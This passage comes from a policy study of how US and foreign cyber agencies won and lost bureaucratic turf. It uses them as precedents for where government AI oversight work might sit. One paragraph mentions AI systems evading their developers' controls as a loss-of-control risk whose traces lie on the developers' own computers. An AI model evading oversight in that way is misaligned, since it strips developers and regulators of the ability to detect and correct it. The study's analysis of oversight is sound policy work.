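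Outbreaks in the news brought in the new staff, while work on a possible future pandemic fell behind. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. A year later the rules had not appeared, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the people working on them. This fits prediction 6, but it is only one delayed policy, and the administration was short of staff almost everywhere.

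The earlier directorate had no statute, and three presidents reshaped it at will, which is consistent with prediction 5. But the later office had a statute and still lost its staff within months. The 2022 law gave the office some protection by allowing the White House to revive it without asking Congress, but it could not make a president hire anyone.

### Whether merging protects a small mission

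The best argument for putting a small mission inside a large body is that a separate office is easy to close. The Heritage Foundation's *Why a Multi-Use Approach Is Essential to the Success of the DHS* made a related case for bringing FEMA into the new department, arguing that the move would remove turf battles and make it easier to work with local fire and police services. The move failed badly at removing turf battles, but FEMA did gain some help from the department's other agencies. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and again in 2017 and 2024, the department sent volunteers from those agencies to help FEMA, including 1,290 people in 2024.

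The comparison between the nuclear and pandemic offices makes a clearer case for merging. When the pandemic office lost its staff, no other office had people to do its coordinating work. When the weapons office closed, much of its work continued under new managers, because the customs agency had its own use for the portals and FEMA already ran training courses. Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate at the National Security Council, also defended merging, writing in 2020 that the 2018 reorganisation had left the White House with a stronger biodefence team. Beth Cameron, who had run the earlier directorate, thought that closing it had slowed the response to COVID-19. Both claims are hard to test, since several countries with elaborate pandemic plans also responded badly.

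After a merger, however, the host tends to keep the parts it can use. Customs officers need working portals every day, but they have much less use for a study of how a smuggler might avoid the portals. Within the department, the job of requesting such a study now falls to a coordinator with less authority than the assistant secretary had.

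## How American cyber agencies won and lost turf

In a 2003 reorganisation, the FBI lost an office meant to protect power grids and telephone networks from computer attack, but it kept the investigators. Like the customs agency with its radiation portals, it ended up with the part it could use every day. American cyber defence is a closer precedent for AI than floods or smuggled uranium, because the danger was new and technical, private companies owned most of what was at risk, and several agencies wanted the work.

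### The FBI's infrastructure centre, 1998 to 2003

In June 1997 an NSA team playing hostile hackers in an exercise called Eligible Receiver broke into Pentagon networks. That October a presidential commission called for a national system to detect attacks on the computers behind services such as electricity and banking. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2001) reports that the commission suggested the FBI as a provisional warning centre because the bureau had already begun such work. The FBI set up its National Infrastructure Protection Center in February 1998. In May President Clinton issued a directive that gave the centre a broad remit that included analysing threats, issuing warnings, investigating attacks and coordinating the response.

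The FBI hosted the centre, but other agencies were supposed to supply many of its staff. The FBI said in 1999 that an intrusion might turn out to be part of a military attack, and that the president would need the facts before choosing a response. A Defense Department official therefore served as deputy director, and a CIA analyst ran the warning section. By early 2001 the CIA's post had been empty for about half of the centre's life. The centre had 13 of the 24 analysts it needed, partly because other agencies had lent fewer people than it expected. Federal agencies often did not report break-ins to the centre because official guidance directed them to a unit in the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings and purchasing.

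The centre did best at helping FBI investigators. It wrote more than 250 technical reports in 1999 and 2000, when the FBI counted over 1,200 open investigations. GAO found that it did much less strategic analysis, which meant judging whether separate incidents added up to a national threat. Most of its warnings concerned attacks already under way. FBI field offices also did not pass on some suspicious activity because it was too minor to justify opening a case. Minor incidents in many places, however, may be the first sign of a large attack.

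This looks like mission capture. The centre had no statute and was housed in a police force, and within three years it was mainly helping to solve crimes, as predictions 5 and 6 would suggest. But GAO also found that nobody had an accepted method for analysing strategic cyber threats, and that industry had not supplied data on its own weak points. An independent office would also have struggled with both problems.

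A harsher article published by the Center for Inquiry (2006), a sceptics' organisation, claims that the FBI's cyber centre spent counterterrorism money on agents who chased ordinary hackers, and that the FBI therefore lacked the resources to follow up a warning about al-Qaeda members at flight schools. The complaint about priorities agrees with GAO's findings, but the article overstates how much one small office affected the FBI's response to the warning.

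In April 2002 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, named Larry Mefford to lead a new Cyber Division, according to Government Executive's *FBI's new Cyber Division quietly ramps up* (2002). Two months later President Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security that would include the infrastructure centre (NIPC). The FBI raised no public objection. In *NIPC's Role in the New Dept of Homeland Security* (2002), Mefford praised the centre as the only federal body with such a comprehensive infrastructure mission and looked forward to its work in the new department.

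The law that created the department moved the centre into it, except for the Computer Investigations and Operations Section, which stayed with the FBI. Four other small programmes went into the same part of the department. GAO published the White House budget office's estimates of how many funded posts moved.

| Programme | Previous home | Funded posts |
|---|---|---|
| National Infrastructure Protection Center | FBI | 307 |
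| National Communications System | Defense Department | 92 |
| Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office | Commerce Department | 35 |
| Federal Computer Incident Response Center | General Services Administration | 25 |
| Energy security and infrastructure simulation | Energy Department | 22 |

The FBI's centre accounted for 307 of the 481 posts, or nearly two-thirds. But these were funded posts, and many of the people who had filled them stayed behind. According to InternetNews' *Help Wanted*, the FBI kept at least a third of the centre's computer crime analysts, and other staff moved to different jobs in the bureau. In February 2004 the new department's cyber division had 21 federal employees and 63 contractors. Comparing those numbers with the 307 posts is rough, because the division was only one part of the directorate that received the posts, but the department had clearly gained far more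 posts than experts.

The FBI meanwhile rebuilt its cyber staff. In May 2002 Mueller made protection against cyberattacks the bureau's third priority, after terrorism and espionage. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004) counts 48 agents at the Cyber Division's headquarters in 2003 and 268 in the field working on cyber crime, plus a classified number on computer intrusions. Some of these posts came from programmes against other kinds of crime. After a blackout hit the north-eastern United States and Canada in August 2003, the FBI helped to check whether anyone had caused it. Mefford (2003), in *FBI Infrastructure Awareness*, reported no sign of terrorism or other crime. The government had founded the infrastructure centre to do this sort of work.

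Prediction 2 therefore holds well. The FBI kept the criminal cases, its core task, and gave up warning and analysis, which were marginal to it. Homeland Security acquired the centre's remit but little of its turf. Prediction 7 gets weaker support. Officials had begun to describe threats to infrastructure as terrorism, and the new counterterrorism department took over the centre, but the same law moved many other programmes that had little to do with computers.

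### Homeland Security's revolving door, 2003 to 2009

Between early 2003 and that June, the government's leading role on computer security passed from an adviser to the president to a division head well down the hierarchy of the Department of Homeland Security. At a hearing that September, published as the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's *The Invisible Battleground* (2005), Representative Zoe Lofgren asked whether anyone was at the department's National Cyber Security Division to answer the phone. She complained that four senior cyber officials had left within six months and that the department had needed more than three months to find a head for the division.

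The new head was Amit Yoran, an executive from the security company Symantec. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress and Challenges in Securing the Nation's Cyberspace* (2004), the division drafted three organisation charts in four months and set no priorities, so its branch chiefs decided among themselves what was critical. It did build a public alert service that soon had more than 250,000 subscribers, but had not worked out what resources it would need to deal with long-term threats to infrastructure.

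The daily work was growing fast. Reported intrusions rose from about 84,000 in 2002 to 137,000 in 2003, according to figures presented to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in 2004. The division's early record fits prediction 6, since alerts and subscribers were easy to count. But the division was also less than a year old, and new offices usually do urgent work before important work.

Yoran left after about a year, reportedly because he felt the administration was neglecting cybersecurity (Scientific American, *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs*). In 2005 the department raised the post to assistant secretary, then took more than a year to fill it.

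The NSA was better placed because it had the engineers and already watched foreign hackers at work. In January 2008 President Bush signed a classified directive that began a programme to protect government networks, and the programme relied heavily on the NSA. CSIA Report (2009) gives its estimated cost as at least $6 billion in 2009 and $30 billion to $40 billion over the following years. The programme also created a small National Cyber Security Center inside Homeland Security to coordinate the agencies, and in March 2008 the entrepreneur Rod Beckström became the center's first director.

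He resigned a year later. In a letter to the new homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, he wrote that the NSA "currently dominates most national cyber-efforts" and called this a bad strategy, according to eWeek's *After Only 12 Months Another U.S. Cyber Chief Resigns*. He said the NSA effectively controlled the department's cyber work through the staff it lent, the technology it installed and a plan to move his centre to the NSA's site at Fort Meade in Maryland. He argued that intelligence officers have a different culture from people who keep networks running, and that letting one organisation monitor all the government's networks would endanger democracy. *Cybersecurity Chief Resigns* (Gorman, 2009) reported that he thought a civilian agency should have a key role.

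Beckström was a disappointed official telling his own side, but he didn't blame only the NSA. He wrote that his centre had received five weeks of funding in its first year because of obstacles in his own department and the White House budget office. The centre had no statute, and its host did not think it worth funding, so prediction 5 holds. Prediction 7 holds too, since a programme that officials had described as defence against foreign spies brought in an intelligence agency and a secret directive. However, foreign spies were breaking into government networks, and the NSA would probably have had a large part however officials had described the programme.

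### Cyber Command and the 2016 directive

Until 2009 the armed forces had separate organisations for defending their own networks and for attacking other people's. In 2008 a malicious program, apparently carried in on a memory stick, spread through classified military computers. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the military to create Cyber Command, which combined defence and attack. He put it at Fort Meade and chose the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, to lead both organisations. Cyber Command began work in May 2010.

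Sharing a head with the NSA gave the new command immediate use of the agency's skills. It also let one person settle a recurring dispute. Spies who have broken into an enemy's network usually want to stay there unnoticed, while military commanders may want to use the same access to shut the network down, which tends to reveal it. Critics thought that no one with a stake in both sides should judge such disputes. In 2013 President Obama's review panel recommended separating the posts, but he declined. By December 2016 he supported separation, but Congress had just forbidden it until the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could certify that it would not harm the command. When Timothy Haugh took over in February 2024, he too got both jobs.

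Under prediction 5, a new body with a powerful host and no statute should take on its host's aims. Cyber Command depended on the NSA for years, but it grew into a force of about 6,200 people in 133 teams with a military job of its own. In 2016 Congress voted to make it a full combatant command, on the same level as the commands that run wars, and it reached that rank in 2018. Unlike Beckström, it had people supplied by the army, navy and air force, and support from the armed services committees. The case is not a clean test, because the NSA and Cyber Command had the same boss and could hardly pursue openly different aims.

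The NSA did lose one part of the contest. In June 2013 its former contractor Edward Snowden revealed how widely it collected communications, and technology companies became reluctant to be seen helping it. At the end of 2014 Congress wrote Homeland Security's cyber operations centre into law. A year later it gave companies legal protection for sharing information about attacks, mainly through Homeland Security's systems. The NSA was as skilled as before, but it had lost the confidence of companies whose cooperation the government needed. This fits Carpenter's account of reputation better than Halperin's account of core tasks.

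Homeland Security also had to settle its boundary with the FBI. If hackers lock a hospital's records, FBI agents want evidence and may prefer to leave the intruder alone for a few days to learn who it is, while Homeland Security's engineers want the intruder out and the records back. On 26 July 2016 President Obama signed a directive, published as the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), that divided the work for attacks serious enough to need a joint response. The FBI would lead the "threat response", which includes collecting evidence and finding the culprits. Homeland Security would lead the "asset response", which Hunton's *White House Releases New Policy on Federal Cyber Incident Response* describes as technical support for victims and repair of weaknesses. The Director of National Intelligence's office would lead on intelligence.

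The directive justified the FBI's role on the grounds that a foreign state might be behind a serious attack, Federal Times (2016) reported. Under the directive, joint groups were also "not to alter agency authorities". James Trainor of the FBI's Cyber Division welcomed it, telling reporters that it "codifies the essential role that the FBI plays", according to Federal News Network. The president had put in writing the turf that the agencies already held. Both kept what they were best known for, so the arrangement fits prediction 4 as well as prediction 2.

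Homeland Security did not have the same standing with victims as the FBI. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 and the company shut down a major fuel line to the East Coast, it went to the FBI. The acting head of Homeland Security's cyber agency told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency and that the FBI had brought the agency in.

### CISA from statute to backlash

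Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018 by reorganising a part of Homeland Security called the National Protection and Programs Directorate. The law added few powers at first, but it gave the agency a more recognisable name, a director and a basis in statute.

CISA's first popular success was in election security. In January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election, the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, had declared voting systems part of the country's critical infrastructure. State officials objected because they feared a federal takeover of elections. CISA's staff won many of them over by offering free security scans and advice without imposing rules. No other federal security agency was doing this on a similar scale, so the case supports prediction 1.

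Congress then gave CISA stronger powers. In January 2021 it let the agency hunt for intruders across civilian government networks and require internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems. In March 2022 it passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to tell CISA about serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Justice Department and the FBI publicly opposed the bill because the reports would go to CISA and not the FBI. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, said it would make the country less safe. The FBI had given up the infrastructure centre without protest in 2003, but its detectives needed prompt news of crimes. Congress still made CISA the recipient, but required it to pass the reports on within 24 hours. Companies would not have to report until CISA issued detailed rules, which it was still postponing in 2025.

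In January 2021 Congress gave the existing cyber agencies a new rival in the White House by creating the post of National Cyber Director. John Bolton, then national security adviser, had abolished the post of White House cyber coordinator in 2018, and a commission of legislators and outside experts had recommended a stronger replacement. The director needs Senate approval and reviews agencies' cyber budgets, but does not run operations.

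Chris Inglis took the post in July 2021, but Congress gave his office no money until that November. He also had to share responsibility for cybersecurity with Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser who was already running much of the government's response to cyberattacks. Both had been senior NSA officials, as had Harry Coker, who became national cyber director in late 2023. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021, had helped to set up Cyber Command. Beckström had worried about the NSA controlling the civilian offices, and by 2021 its former staff were running them. This may have done more to spread the NSA's outlook than any directive, though it also made cooperation easier.

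By then, part of CISA's election work had made it enemies. Before the 2020 vote, its staff passed reports of false information, such as wrong polling dates, from election officials to social media companies. It also ran a web page that rebutted rumours. Nine days after the vote, CISA and its partners described the election as the most secure in American history. Five days later, President Trump, who was claiming fraud, fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs.

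Republicans came to see the work on false information as censorship. In 2022 two states and several individuals sued the federal government over its dealings with the platforms, and in October 2023 an appeals court ordered CISA, among others, to stop pressing companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court threw the case out in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government had caused them harm. The agency had already lost support because of the dispute, and in September 2023 about half of House Republicans voted to cut its budget by a quarter.

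CISA had stopped forwarding reports to the platforms by the 2022 elections, before any court ordered it to. That supports prediction 3, that agencies shed work that makes enemies. But CISA did not regain the support it had lost by doing the work. The task was defensible, because election officials had asked for the help and a false polling date can stop people from voting. It was also far removed from protecting computers, and under Wilson's rules CISA should have left it to someone else.

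### CISA after the cuts

Trump returned to office in January 2025, when CISA had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of nearly $3 billion. Within weeks the agency stopped funding a centre that shared threat information among election offices. In April Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs and a review of the agency's conduct. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* a plan to remove about 1,300 people, and described the White House as still angry about what it saw as the suppression of conservative views.

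The cuts hurt the daily defence of networks less than the study of rare disasters, as prediction 6 implies. The plan singled out the National Risk Management Center, the part of CISA that studied how a failure in one kind of infrastructure could spread to others. In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security laid off staff in units that dealt with outside partners and with the security of chemical plants. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Cybersecurity Division had no layoffs, and that the department was ordering CISA employees to move to the immigration and border agencies. The department made similar transfers of FEMA staff that year. But the chemical unit was vulnerable for a simpler reason, because the law behind its inspections had expired in July 2023 and Congress never renewed it.

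By August 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff, and House Democrats asked GAO to find out what the agency could no longer do (DiMolfetta 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). In June its infrastructure security chief had left to work for the National Cyber Director (DiMolfetta 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*). The Director's office had struggled for money in 2021, but it could now hire a senior official from an agency many times its size.

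CISA did start to rebuild. In September its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance and that he was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, found that the agency had scaled back its help to infrastructure operators while the administration promoted AI tools for defending them.

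CISA also lacked a Senate-confirmed director. An earlier nominee had never taken office, and the agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when the president nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to hold up the nomination over LoSapio's remarks about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, which makes his confirmation harder.

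CISA lost a third of its staff because the president was hostile to it, not because a rival agency set out to take its work. None of the seven predictions directly covers this. Prediction 5 comes closest because it concerns control from above, but it was about offices without a statute, and CISA had one. CISA kept its legal powers, so a later administration could rebuild it without a new law.

### What carried turf

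Technical skill mattered more than legal authority in the long run. The oldest evidence comes from NIST, which now hosts CAISI. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a role in protecting sensitive civilian computer systems. Congress objected, and in a 1987 act it gave the job of setting security standards for those systems to the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. NIST had few specialists, and an agreement it signed in 1989 left it dependent on the NSA, which had other aims, for technical advice. In 2013 press reports based on Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in an encryption standard that NIST had published, and NIST advised people to stop using it.

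A statute protected an agency's existence and powers. The FBI's infrastructure centre and Beckström's centre had no statute behind them, and both soon disappeared. Money mattered less. Homeland Security's cyber division had $79 million for 2004 but could not say what its spending priorities were, and CISA's much larger budget did not protect the agency from a president who disliked it.

Access to secrets helped the NSA when the task was to identify who had broken into a network. After 2013, it became a handicap when companies were deciding whom to trust with their own information. Victims and partners therefore influenced which agency held the turf, even though they didn't set the agencies' remits.

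The NSA could build up its expertise in-house over decades and lend it to weaker agencies on its own terms, but no agency has a comparable lead over the AI companies. An agency's skill in testing models doesn't count for much unless the developer grants access or a law compels it to. Under a voluntary scheme, companies can therefore strengthen one agency against another by choosing which sees their models first.

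Private firms held much of the expertise in cyber defence too, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. In December 2020 a security company, FireEye, exposed a Russian break-in at several federal departments that the agencies had missed. But FireEye was selling protection against other people's attacks, while AI developers are experts on a danger that comes from their own products. An agency that relies on their knowledge therefore relies on the firms it is testing. The NSA's old advantage carries over to one part of AI risk, the hacking skills of AI models, and the June 2026 order gave the agency a central role there.

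### The worst case beside the daily work

Fear of a crippling attack, which people in the 1990s called an electronic Pearl Harbor, led to the creation of the infrastructure centre. In June 2002 the centre's director, Ronald Dick, told a meeting of security executives that he most feared a physical attack combined with a cyberattack on emergency telephone lines or the power grid. He was still preoccupied with such a scenario after leaving the FBI, as PBS's March 2003 interview *Ron Dick* shows. But the centre's field squads mostly worked on much smaller crimes.

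Officials never stopped worrying about cyberattacks on infrastructure, but for long periods few people worked on the problem full time. Several events drew attention back to it. In a 2007 test for Homeland Security, engineers at a government laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands through a computer. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that Chinese state hackers had hidden inside the networks of American infrastructure, in some cases for at least five years, and were preparing to disrupt it in a crisis.

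The 2024 warning is the best evidence that concern about catastrophe can survive routine work. It also shows that the concern needed signs of a real threat. Investigators could find the hackers' traces and attribute them to a rival state, which gave each of the three agencies a reason to treat the worst case as part of its core task. When the danger was only a scenario, the work on it fell to a small group of analysts in the late 1990s and a risk centre that was among the first targets for cuts in 2025.

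Misuse of AI by a foreign state could attract the same agencies for the same reasons. But loss of control involves no foreign enemy for them to find. The closest equivalent to the traces the hackers left would be records of AI systems evading their developers' controls, and most of those records are on the developers' own computers.

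## How cyber agencies developed in other countries

Rod Beckström resigned in 2009 because he thought the NSA had too much influence over American civilian cyber defence. Six years later the British government put its own civilian cyber defence inside GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Germany, France and Israel had by then placed theirs elsewhere in government, and the EU had an agency that belonged to no national government. Comparing these five cases helps to separate the effects of an agency's host from what the agency would have done anyway.

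### Britain: inside GCHQ

Around 2009, some 15 British departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cybersecurity. According to Robert Hannigan's *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019), only two parts of government employed real experts. MI5, the domestic security service, had a small team advising companies that ran essential services. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had an arm called CESG that protected government communications. Hannigan was GCHQ's director when the government decided what to do with these bodies, so he knows the story well but has a stake in how it is told.

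The British government launched a £650 million cyber programme in 2010, and GCHQ received nearly 60 per cent of the spending because it had the skills. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained that companies were getting advice from too many places. Many departments wanted to put the existing units in one building but keep control of their own. George Osborne, the finance minister, preferred a single organisation, and in November 2015 he announced that it would report to GCHQ. GCHQ had the expertise and the secret data, and Hannigan adds that foreign intelligence agencies would share information with it more easily than with a new civil service body.

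The head of MI5, Andrew Parker, then gave up his cyber team, which Hannigan thinks persuaded other departments to give way. This fits prediction 2, because cyber was marginal to MI5's advisory unit, which worked mostly on physical terrorism. CERT-UK, a two-year-old team that handled cyber incidents, also moved to the new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and closed, the minister Ben Gummer (2016) told Parliament that October. The police kept criminal cases because British governments do not direct police investigations. The NCSC began work with about 700 people, according to UKAuthority.

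GCHQ became the host because ministers wanted it to, but it was reluctant in some ways. Many of its staff saw a posting to CESG as a step down from spying, and CESG was unsure that it wanted responsibility for the whole country. Halperin would have expected this reluctance, since GCHQ's essence was collecting intelligence.

Hannigan and his colleagues also turned work down. They resisted suggestions that the centre regulate companies, because firms would tell a regulator less about break-ins, and they left cyber skills policy to the digital ministry. This is some evidence for Prediction 3, that offices shed tasks that make enemies, though refusing a task is easier than dropping one.

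Prediction 7, that the word "security" brings in intelligence agencies and secrecy, fits Britain poorly. An intelligence agency did get the work, but secrecy did not follow. In HM Government's *Prospectus Introducing the National Cyber Security Centre* (2016), Osborne promised that the centre would have "a strong public face". The centre opened its headquarters in a commercial building in central London, took in staff on loan from industry, and published the reasoning behind its technical advice so that outsiders could criticise it. Several hundred of its people still worked in GCHQ's secure buildings, and Hannigan concedes that its funding was opaque, but it was far more open than GCHQ had ever been.

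The host had a clearer effect on the centre's priorities. Ciaran Martin, its first chief executive, later said that his biggest regret was underestimating organised crime, according to ITPro's *NCSC founder details 'biggest regret' in underestimating organised cyber crime*. He explained that the centre, as part of GCHQ, had an incentive to concentrate on attacks by major states. This is a mild case of mission capture. Prediction 6 would have led us to expect a focus on crime, since criminal attacks are far more numerous than state attacks and therefore easier to count. Martin's early priorities were still reasonable, since the British government blamed North Korea for the largest incident of the centre's first years, the WannaCry malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

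### Germany: in the same ministry as the police

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) opened in January 1991. Its staff came from the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service. Creating the BSI separated the people who protect codes from the people who break into foreign communications. The BND answers to the chancellor's office, while the BSI answers to the Interior Ministry.

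The Interior Ministry also oversees the federal criminal police, the domestic intelligence service and an office that obtains hacking tools for both. Herpig (2020), in *Die „Unabhängigkeit“ des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*, an analysis of the agency's independence, argues that this shared oversight is the underlying problem. If a researcher reports a flaw in a popular phone's software to the BSI, the agency should press the manufacturer to repair it. But detectives who answer to the same minister may need the flaw to stay open so they can read a suspect's messages. In 2020 a single division of the ministry supervised the BSI and handled much of the work that conflicted with the BSI's.

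In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik reported that the BSI had helped the criminal police to program spyware. Herpig writes that, on a charitable reading, the BSI only made the spyware safer from criminals and foreign spies. The BSI has denied passing on flaws for offensive use. Herpig worries that researchers and companies could stop reporting flaws, though he doesn't show that reports fell. He cites survey research in which people rated the BSI as especially competent and upright on computer security, and rated the ministry, the police and the intelligence services much lower. The BSI published that research itself, but the difference in ratings suggests that an agency can have more public trust than its host ministry.

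The interior ministry also helped the BSI grow. By 2020 the BSI had more than 1,400 posts and a budget of €163 million, which made it the largest cybersecurity agency in the EU. Herpig points out that an independent BSI would have to argue for its own money. Moving it to the economy ministry might only replace the current conflict with one over what strict security standards would cost German firms. He suggests that, for the near term, the interior ministry should check only whether the BSI acts lawfully, so that it could no longer order the agency to help with spyware.

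German governments have been slow to change the BSI's position. In 2018 the Greens asked the government to move responsibility for computer security out of the Interior Ministry. The government refused because it thought the existing structure made it easier to coordinate the security agencies, according to the parliamentary research service's *Zu den Aufgaben des Bundesamts für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2019). The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to make the BSI more independent. In April 2022 the Interior Ministry told an enquirer by letter that it was not treating the strengthening of the BSI as a single project (BMI, 2022).

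In October 2022 the interior minister removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a television programme questioned his contacts with a lobby group. Two years later, according to D64's *Unabhängigkeit des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI)* (2024), campaigners were opposing a change to civil service law that would make it easier to dismiss his successor. Prediction 5 concerns offices without a statute, but the BSI has a statute and its host, the interior ministry, still controls its leadership.

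The BSI's remit has kept widening. Since 2015 operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious attacks to it. In November 2026 parliament passed a government bill that gave the BSI more power to protect federal systems (Bundesregierung 2026). The bill also gave the federal police forces, which answer to the same ministry as the BSI, their own powers to stop cyberattacks. The governing parties voted for it in the lower house (*Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* 2026), and the upper house agreed later that month (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* 2026).

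### France: under the prime minister

France decided to split cyber attack from defence before it created its cyber agency. In a June 2008 white paper, the government announced a capability for offensive cyber operations and, separately, an agency under the prime minister to protect information systems. The armed forces ministry got the offensive role. Daviot (2020) contrasts this with the countries most active in the field at the time, which had given both jobs to their intelligence services.

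A decree of July 2009 created France's cyber agency, ANSSI, inside the secretariat that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister. According to ANSSI's press pack, it replaced a smaller directorate in the same secretariat. No other ministry lost a unit, and the armed forces gained a task, which probably explains why the agency's creation was so quiet.

Guillaume Poupard, who ran ANSSI from 2014 to 2022, defended the "strict" separation of defensive from offensive work, arguing in *Le modèle français de cybersécurité* (2019) that ten years of experience had confirmed the choice. Because of the separation, a hospital that calls ANSSI after a break-in does not have to wonder whether the agency would like to exploit the same vulnerability. But most of the praise for the French model comes from the officials who ran it, and I know of no survey that compares French trust in ANSSI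 with German trust in the BSI. Defenders also need to know what spies have learned about attackers, so since 2018 the government has had a coordination centre where ANSSI meets the intelligence services and the military.

ANSSI began with sensitive government systems. A 2013 law let it impose security rules on companies that provide vital services. ANSSI's *What we do* (2022) described a remit that also covered everyone involved in the country's digital transformation. Members of the Assemblée nationale later questioned whether one central agency could manage cybersecurity for every public body, including town councils and hospitals.

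France is also evidence against prediction 7. The white paper treated cyberattacks as a matter of national security, as British strategy did, but the French government kept its agency out of the intelligence services, so this view of the threat did not determine where the agency was housed.

### Israel: the security services object

Israel, like France, put its civilian cyber agency under the prime minister, but its security services fought it. A government resolution of August 2011 created a National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office to advise on policy and coordinate ministries. The resolution exempted the army, the police, the foreign intelligence service Mossad and the domestic security service Shin Bet, according to *Cyber Reform in Israel at an Impasse* (Chachko, 2017). These services therefore had little reason to object to the bureau.

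In February 2015 the government created a National Cyber Defense Authority with operational responsibility for stopping attacks. The resolution was ambiguous, because one clause preserved Shin Bet's legal powers while another invited a plan to move Shin Bet's job of protecting critical computer systems to the new authority. Parliament amended the law in August 2016 to allow the transfer. The amendment covered most of the organisations with vital systems and would expire at the end of 2018, according to iHLS's *Organizational Shift Regarding Cybersecurity*. That same month a parliamentary subcommittee reported turf wars, though it saw some improvement after Shin Bet and the authority signed an understanding in June.

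The quarrel became public in April 2017, when a letter to the prime minister and cabinet leaked. In it, the heads of Mossad and Shin Bet, the army's deputy chief of staff and the director general of the defence ministry objected to a bill that would make the authority's powers permanent, because it "ignores the existing authorities of the security agencies". They also said they had been promised full coordination, according to Israel National News. Two days after the leak, Prime Minister Netanyahu's office announced that the authority had stopped a cyberattack on 120 Israeli targets. Chachko calls the announcement unusual, and it looks like an attempt to build the authority's reputation quickly.

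By 2018 the bureau and the authority had merged into one National Cyber Directorate. *The New Israeli Cyber Draft Bill* (Cahane) reports that a new draft law defined the directorate as an operational security body. The intelligence agencies had objected that the civilian agency would interfere with them, but now civil libertarians objected that it would resemble an intelligence agency. The Israel Internet Association wrote that a reader of the bill gets the feeling that "a new intelligence agency is being established" (Kabir, 2018, *Advocacy Group Likens Israeli Cyber Bill to a “New Intelligence Agency”*).

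In May 2025 the general cyber law had still not passed. Gaby Portnoy, the directorate's former head, explained the delay to The Jerusalem Post: "Each security body has its idea of how things should be." In The Times of Israel's *Why is Israel’s new proposed cybersecurity law raising hackles?*, the legal scholar Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler credits the directorate with "self-restraint" in the absence of the law, but she thinks a newer draft would let it monitor all internet traffic.

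This is close to what prediction 5 describes. The office has no statute of its own and has strong rivals. It has lasted for more than a decade because the prime minister wanted it, but with less power than its founders intended. Prediction 2 fits less well. Shin Bet handed over most of the protective work, which was arguably marginal to it, yet its chief still signed a letter against the bill. He may have cared more about the precedent than about the work itself.

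### The EU: an agency on a temporary contract

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began in 2004 with a five-year mandate. It would give advice, while national governments kept control of incidents and anything that touched national security. Its potential rivals were therefore national bodies such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI. These are much larger than ENISA, and their governments vote on its powers.

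EU legislators extended the mandate of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, three times before making it permanent in 2019. According to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity Act*, the change also gave ENISA a central part in a common system for certifying that products are secure, work that served the single market and that no other EU body was doing. ENISA could also help member states handle incidents, but only if they asked. In January 2026 the Commission proposed that ENISA should issue early alerts and support responses to ransomware, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*.

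ENISA grew slowly, in areas where national agencies had the least to lose. Europol's difficulties with national police forces are a parallel, though ENISA asked national agencies for less.

### Four hosts compared

The table omits ENISA because it has no national host. France and Israel have separate rows because their agencies had the same kind of host but very different results.

| Host | Technical skill | Public trust | Openness | Breadth of remit |
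|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service (Britain) | Immediate access to the state's best specialists and to secret data | Industry supported the choice, by Hannigan's account | Much more open than GCHQ, but with a closed part and opaque funding | Advice and major incidents for the whole economy; no regulation; slow to focus on crime |
| Interior ministry (Germany) | Began with BND cipher staff and became the EU's largest cyber agency | High for the BSI, low for the ministry | Public warnings, but doubts about what happens to reported flaws | Very broad, from federal networks to consumers |
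| Prime minister's office (France) | Built up its own staff, away from the offensive side | Little evidence beyond the agency's own account | Publishes technical advice, but has usually left ministers to name attacking states | Broad, perhaps too broad for one agency |
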